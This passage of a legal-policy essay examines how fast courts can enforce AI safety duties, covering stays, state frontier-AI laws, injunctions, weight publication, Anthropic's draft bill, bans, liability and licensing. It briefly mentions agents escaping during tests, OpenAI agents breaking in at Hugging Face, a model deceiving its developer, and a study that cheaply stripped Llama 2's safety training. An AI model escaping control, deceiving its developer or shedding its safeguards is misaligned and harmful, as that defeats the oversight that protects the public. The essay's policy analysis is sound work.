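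1. whether the party asking for the stay has made a strong showing that it is likely to win its appeal
2. whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
3. whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties
4. where the public interest lies

When a court decides whether to stay an order pending appeal, the two most important factors are whether the appeal is likely to succeed and whether the party seeking the stay would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, and even proving it does not entitle a party to a stay. A developer ordered to hold back a model would probably point to sales it could never recover. A large bond to cover those losses would weaken that argument.

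Stays account for most of the delay in Epic's case. Gonzalez Rogers refused to suspend her 2021 injunction, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it the day before it was due to take effect. It remained suspended until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 January 2024. The suspension lasted about 25 of the almost 44 months, and Apple kept its old rule against sending customers elsewhere until it ended.

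The Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the contempt ruling in 2025, and Apple has charged no commission on outside purchases since. That gave Apple more reason to hurry. It got the Ninth Circuit to speed up its appeal and waived a 14-day waiting period at the U.S. Supreme Court, according to that court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026).

Apple still tried to stop Gonzalez Rogers from deciding what commission it could charge. On 6 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed to delay returning the case to her, then reversed itself on 28 April. On 4 May Apple asked the Supreme Court to step in, and Justice Kagan refused two days later. In August Gonzalez Rogers refused to wait, saying that Apple wanted "delay and delay and delay". Apple's *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026) responds that any litigant may appeal and that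 the company had moved quickly. Kagan paused the proceedings on 12 August and let them resume the next day.

That one-day pause was an administrative stay, which gives judges time to read the papers before they decide whether a longer stay is justified. Justice Barrett warned appeals courts in 2024 not to let administrative stays drag on, because a long one has the same effect as a stay that nobody has justified.

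The justices will hear Apple's case on 11 January 2027 and will probably rule by early July, more than two years after the contempt finding.

Apple's two emergency requests were unusually quick. In the Supreme Court's 2024–25 term, the average time from filing to final order was just over 32 days, excluding death penalty cases and refiled requests, according to Taraleigh Davis's *Is the emergency docket really for emergencies?*. Her data cover applications from the 2016–17 term to 25 August 2025. Cases about business and economic regulation, which might include a dispute over an AI order, were the slowest, at 51 days. The five slowest took 82 to 85 days.

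A slow decision at this stage mostly hurts the side asking the higher court to step in. If the lower court has refused a stay, the developer has to obey the order while it waits. If the lower court has granted one, the plaintiff has to wait without the order's protection.

### How courts can go faster

Judges can set an early trial. Bray (2026), a law review article on the purposes of preliminary injunctions, argues that nobody needs one just to get a faster decision, because courts have other tools for that. On this view, a preliminary injunction is useful mainly when one side could use the time before the final ruling to limit what the court can then order.

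An early trial can replace an early order only if it takes place before the event the plaintiff wants to prevent. In Musk's case against OpenAI, Judge Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial in place of an injunction, but the trial was delayed to 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had finished restructuring by then.

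The same judge had moved much faster in Epic's original case. She granted a preliminary injunction in 2020 and held the trial eight months later, according to Fortune. She ruled about 13 months after Epic sued, but the stay then delayed her order for nearly twice that long. Quick enforcement therefore requires a quick appeal as well as a quick trial, and an appeals court that suspends an order can at least put the case at the front of its calendar.

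If the facts are mostly undisputed, a judge can skip the trial. Lin did this for Anthropic, deciding the whole case 78 days after the company asked her to. Law Street Media found that judges take an average of 131 days to rule on such requests in the fastest federal district and 289 in the slowest.

Some courts routinely move cases quickly. The federal court for eastern Virginia has been known as the "Rocket Docket" since the 1950s, when one of its judges sat on Saturdays and holidays, fined late lawyers and refused to postpone trials. A plaintiff can sue there only if the case has some connection to the area.

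A judge could also order a developer to give the court and the plaintiff 30 days' notice before releasing a model. Similarly, companies planning a large merger must already notify the federal government and usually wait 30 days before closing. Notice would cost a developer little if it planned its releases a month ahead, so the bond could be small. Notice would not address dangers that arise before release, such as an agent escaping during a test.

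### Court time and release time

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, or about one every 12 days, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Florida's motion against OpenAI was pending throughout. Federal judges take two months on average to rule on a preliminary injunction, and a developer matching Google DeepMind's pace would release about five models in that time.

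An order that named only the newest model would therefore often be out of date by the time the judge signed it. But an order can also cover later models. Mehta's judgment covers Google's Gemini app, even though the government sued before Gemini existed, and Florida wants an order covering every new OpenAI model. Under an order like that, frequent releases give a company more chances to violate it.

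Seven weeks at one company is also a small sample, and some releases matter more than others. A cheaper version of an existing model may add no new danger. Training a much more capable one usually takes months, which gives a court more time than the gap between releases suggests.

Frequent releases can also make a plaintiff's evidence out of date. If a plaintiff proves that one model gives instructions for making a weapon, the developer can replace it before the ruling and say that the new one is fixed. The plaintiff then has to test again, perhaps with less access than before. A judge could prevent this by requiring the developer to show that the replacement doesn't have the same fault, much as the Amsterdam judge did when Offlimits proved that Grok's safeguards had failed once.

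## Which AI safety duties need a fast court order

Court delays matter more for some AI safety duties than for others. If a developer publishes its safety plan three months late, the public still gets the plan, but a judge can do almost nothing three months after a developer posts a dangerous model's weights online.

A duty needs a fast court order when breaking it causes irreversible harm, the harm can happen before a trial, and a later fine would not deter the company. If one of these conditions is missing, a slower remedy is usually good enough. Even when a duty meets all three conditions, a plaintiff must show under *Winter* that the harm is likely before a judge will grant the order.

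### What three state laws provide

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53, California's 2025 AI statute. All three laws place their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. None of the laws forbids developers from releasing a dangerous model.

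Two earlier versions did, and they also let the state ask for a court order:

| Law | Status | Who can sue for penalties | Maximum penalty | Does the law itself provide for an order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Only to protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
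| SB 315 (Illinois) | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Only to protect whistleblowers, through a separate act |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Never took effect | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
| SB 1047 (California) | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Attorney general | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Yes |

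The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, damages and fines. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use.

New York made a similar retreat. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had a comparable ban and allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, because she thought it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the whole text. They removed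 the ban and the injunction clause and cut the fines by 90%, as the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) shows.

The remaining fines are too small to deter a large developer. For Anthropic, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay to a new model cost the company about $333 million in profit. A developer that skipped a 30-day test its own framework required could gain far more than it paid in fines, even if it knew the state would catch it. SB 1047's fines would have come closer to matching that profit. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, they could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Worries about reputation and private lawsuits also deter developers.

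An attorney general might still get an order under another law, because all three statutes preserve existing remedies. California could argue that breaking SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions. New York's attorney general can use a general law against repeated or persistent illegality in business. But many New York statutes provide for an injunction directly. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 743* (Public.Law), for example, does so without requiring proof of injury. The legislature took such a clause out of the RAISE Act, so a developer could argue that a judge should not put it back.

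### Duties that can usually wait

A court order to publish a safety plan still gets the plan published, even if the order comes late. Outsiders lose the chance to object before a release, but SB 53 gives them little chance anyway. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may publish its report on a new model when it releases the model, and it has 30 days to publish a change to its framework. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have held back, and explain the change a few weeks later.

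The duty to make honest safety claims usually doesn't need a fast court order either. A court can later order a correction or refunds, though it can't reverse the choices people made while the company was misleading them. Speed matters when officials are about to allow a release based on a false test result, but in that case an order delaying the release would be more useful than a correction.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes large developers hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. If a company skips an audit, a court can order one later. The auditor might then be examining the safeguards of a model the company had already replaced, which would make the audit less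 useful but usually wouldn't be dangerous.

Incident reports are more urgent. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report that arrives months late still helps investigators, but by then nobody can warn the victims or contain the danger.

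A court order can rarely recover that time, because the state usually doesn't know about an incident the developer has hidden. Once the state knows enough to sue, it can issue a warning itself. The most useful fast order would require the developer to keep its logs.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, which limits the reporting duties an attorney general can enforce. Under all three laws, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, unless the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The first version of the RAISE Act covered the theft or escape of weights without requiring an injury, as long as it was evidence of increased risk.

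### Duties that cannot wait

Suppose an engineer warns that a model is unsafe ten days before its release, and the company fires her. A judge can restore her job and lost pay a year later. By then the model is out, and colleagues who saw her fired may have kept quiet about other problems.

SB 53 handles whistleblower protection better than any other duty. An employee can ask a state court for an early order, and the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must consider whether firing the employee would discourage others from speaking up. The company cannot get the order suspended during an appeal. In *Starbucks v. McKinney*, the Supreme Court found that the statute at issue lacked this kind of clear wording.

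SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature removed contractors from the bill, although outside contractors often test models. Illinois relies on its general Whistleblower Act, which allows preliminary injunctions but, unlike SB 53, does not direct judges to grant them on reasonable cause. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees must rely on the state's general labor law.

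Blocking a known dangerous user meets all three conditions. The harm can be fatal, it can happen within days, and a later fine paid to the state does not help the victim. The order also puts little burden on the company, as in Jane Doe's case. None of the three state laws requires a developer to block anyone, so a plaintiff has to base the duty on general law, such as negligence.

Protecting minors also often requires a fast order, at least when a plaintiff can point to a specific fault. A late order can protect other children but not a child who has already died. A large company can usually pay damages for a single death, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it more here than it would for a catastrophe. California's law on companion chatbots lets an injured person sue for an injunction and at least $1,000 per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22605* (2026). New York's approach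 is better suited to prevention because the state's attorney general can sue an operator that is "about to engage" in a violation, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1703* (2026).

A court can't retrieve stolen weights, so an order to secure them is useful only before the theft. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights and to do what it describes. Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, but some of the harm a thief might do with the model would fall on others. Almost nobody outside the company would know about a security hole, so an attorney general would probably hear of it from an employee. The early order that protects whistleblowers may therefore make other early orders possible.

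The last duty is to refrain from training or releasing a dangerous model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, even a late order can stop most of the harm. Suppose a model causes an expected $10 million of harm every day for the 18 months before trial, or about $5.4 billion in total. A judge who ordered its withdrawal after two months, the average wait for a ruling on a federal preliminary injunction, would prevent about $4.8 billion of that harm. The order would prevent much less if a single attack in the first week caused most of the harm.

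Developers can withdraw such a model quickly. In June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers following a government directive, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The same briefing describes a suit in which the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose ask a court to stop OpenAI from operating ChatGPT Health, its health information service, until an independent evaluator has examined it.

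Training is different because the danger can arise before any release, for example if an agent escapes from a test. A late order can still make the company stop training or delete the model, provided no copy has left its control. But it cannot undo a break-in or make the researchers forget what they learned.

| Duty | What a late order still achieves | What is lost | Is a fast order needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
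| Publish a safety plan before release | The plan | Outsiders' chance to object in time | No |
| Make honest safety claims | A correction, perhaps refunds | Choices people made while misled | Rarely |
| Hire outside auditors | An audit | Findings about models since replaced | No |
| Report incidents | A report for investigators | Time to warn people and contain the danger | Mainly to preserve records |
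| Not punish whistleblowers | The job and back pay | Warnings from colleagues who kept quiet | Yes |
| Block a known dangerous user | Protection from further harm | The victim's safety in the meantime | Yes |
| Protect minors | A safer product for other children | The safety of children already harmed | Yes, for a specific fault |
| Secure model weights | Better security for the next model | Control of the stolen copies | Yes, if someone knows of a security hole |
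| Not train a dangerous model | An end to training, or deletion | Damage from any escape | Yes, if training itself is dangerous |
| Not release a dangerous model on the company's own computers | Withdrawal | Safety until the withdrawal | Yes |
| Not publish a dangerous model's weights | Almost nothing | Control of every copy | Yes, before publication |

### Why publishing weights is the clearest case

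Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot see how people use those copies, fix faults in them or block anyone from using them. A court order against the developer would not bind the people who have already downloaded the weights.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading.

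Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed in 2023 that they could undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A promise to publish a model "with safeguards" therefore gives little protection against someone who wants to misuse it.

Wrongly delaying publication is also easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. If a judge wrongly delays publication for 60 days, the developer can publish on day 61. Researchers and small companies lose two months of access, which is a real but limited harm. If the judge wrongly allows publication, nobody can reverse it.

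This does not justify an order against every open model. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking the release of another removes little risk. A plaintiff would have to show that the new model makes some serious harm easier than existing open models do. The developer would probably also raise a First Amendment defense.

### Anthropic's proposal for a court test

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company confirmed the draft was its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model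 that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for an order, and according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), that judge would be in Washington, D.C.

The numbers resemble those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, while Anthropic's draft requires an imminent one. Anthropic had asked for more in June, when its policy framework called for governments to have the power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines linked to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework also covered the danger of AI speeding up AI development, as Quartz (2026) reported. Politico's list of the risks in the October draft does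 not include that danger.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The June directive partly supports this argument, since the government got two models taken offline without going to a judge. Whether the draft would have prevented that depends on whether it displaces the government's other powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise part of the bill.

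Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, defends the draft because he thinks a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles, though he is uneasy about a company writing the test it would have to pass. A judge would also protect developers from a government that wanted to punish them, and Anthropic needed that protection earlier in the year.

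### Can the government prove an imminent risk in time?

A court that requires "imminent" harm may look at the wrong moment. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the work would take a year. The deaths would be at least a year away, but the last chance to prevent them is before the weights are published. A judge who asked only when people would die could refuse the order, and a later judge could not undo the release.

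A judge could read "imminent" more broadly. Federal hazardous waste law covers waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that the threat must exist now but its effects may come later. Anthropic's draft would work better if Congress wrote this meaning into it, or replaced "imminent" with a test of whether a later order could still prevent the harm.

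A developer could also release a model before a court ruled, unless the law made it wait. The draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare a case. Jane Doe got her order four days after suing, and Anthropic got its injunction in 17. Even if the department filed at once, a ruling would probably come one to three weeks after the assessment.

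Most of the evidence would belong to the developer, including its test results, its logs and the model itself. The evaluators would see some of it, but the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings, and they would know that it could hire someone else next time. Their 72-hour duty also covers only imminent risks, so the department might never hear from them about a serious risk that they did not consider imminent.

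One solution is to make the developer wait while the judge decides, and to require it to prove that its safeguards work once someone credibly shows a single failure. The judge in Amsterdam shifted the burden of proof to xAI in much this way. Under this approach, weak evidence could delay a harmless model, so the waiting period should be short.

### A waiting period or a ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than his company's draft in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

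This plan would solve some of the problems with the October draft. Evaluators inside a lab could see the evidence before a dispute began, and power over training could address dangers that arise before release. The wait would also give a court time to rule in many cases. But the wait would apply to building the next model, so it might not delay the public release of the current one.

Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. The concern is reasonable, because large developers can afford evaluators and delays more easily than small ones. It is weaker if the rules apply only to the few companies that can train the strongest models.

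The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. That month, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

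Under a ban, the government would only have to prove that a system has a forbidden trait, whereas Anthropic's draft requires a judge to predict a disaster. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would destroy the habitat of an endangered fish. The justices did not weigh the fish against the dam, because in their view Congress had already made that choice. The Court has since held that judges keep their usual discretion unless a statute clearly removes it, so an AI ban would need clear wording to have the same effect.

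The traits would be hard to define. A broad list could cover useful systems that people already use, and Reason argues that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A narrow list would let a company build something just as dangerous in a different way. Congress can correct a ban that goes too far, as it did when it exempted the Tennessee dam in 1979, but judges would have to apply the ban until then.

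### Could licensing, regulators or liability work better?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, is a standard account of when lawsuits control risk well. Liability works best when companies know more than the government about their risks, can pay for the harm they cause, and expect their victims to sue. AI developers do know more than the government, but they could not pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing a $1 trillion accident, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $30 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $3 billion, so it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the accident.

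Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024. Courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that show a developer was risking an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still could. This would work only if such accidents happen before a disaster and lead to successful lawsuits.

Mandatory insurance could also help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to demand testing. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but federal law caps the industry's total liability. Insurers would find AI risks harder to price because there is little history of large losses, and no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar accident. Insurance therefore seems better suited to the ordinary harms of chatbots and agents than to catastrophes.

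A regulator with its own powers can act faster than a court, as the June 2026 directive and the European Commission's power to keep a model off the market both show. But a fast order can do needless harm. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. If the company was right, its customers lost two models for little benefit. A quick court review afterwards would limit such mistakes without slowing the first response.

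State regulators have weaker tools. New York's financial regulator can write rules under the amended RAISE Act, and developers must file a disclosure statement with it before operating in the state. But the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the fine for not filing at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Regulators also need staff who can test advanced models. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing center $100 million a year, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

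Licensing would do the most to reduce the need for fast court orders, because a developer could not release a model until a regulator approved it. The developer would also have to produce evidence that the model is safe, as American drug makers already do for new drugs. However, a slow or overcautious regulator would hold back useful models, and approval does not guarantee safety, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

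Licensing would still need courts, but it would make their job easier. If a developer tried to release an unlicensed model, a judge would only have to confirm that it had no license, which takes far less time than deciding whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe. Courts would also have to hear challenges from companies that thought the regulator had unfairly refused them a license. Those cases could take months without endangering anyone, because the models would stay unreleased in the meantime.
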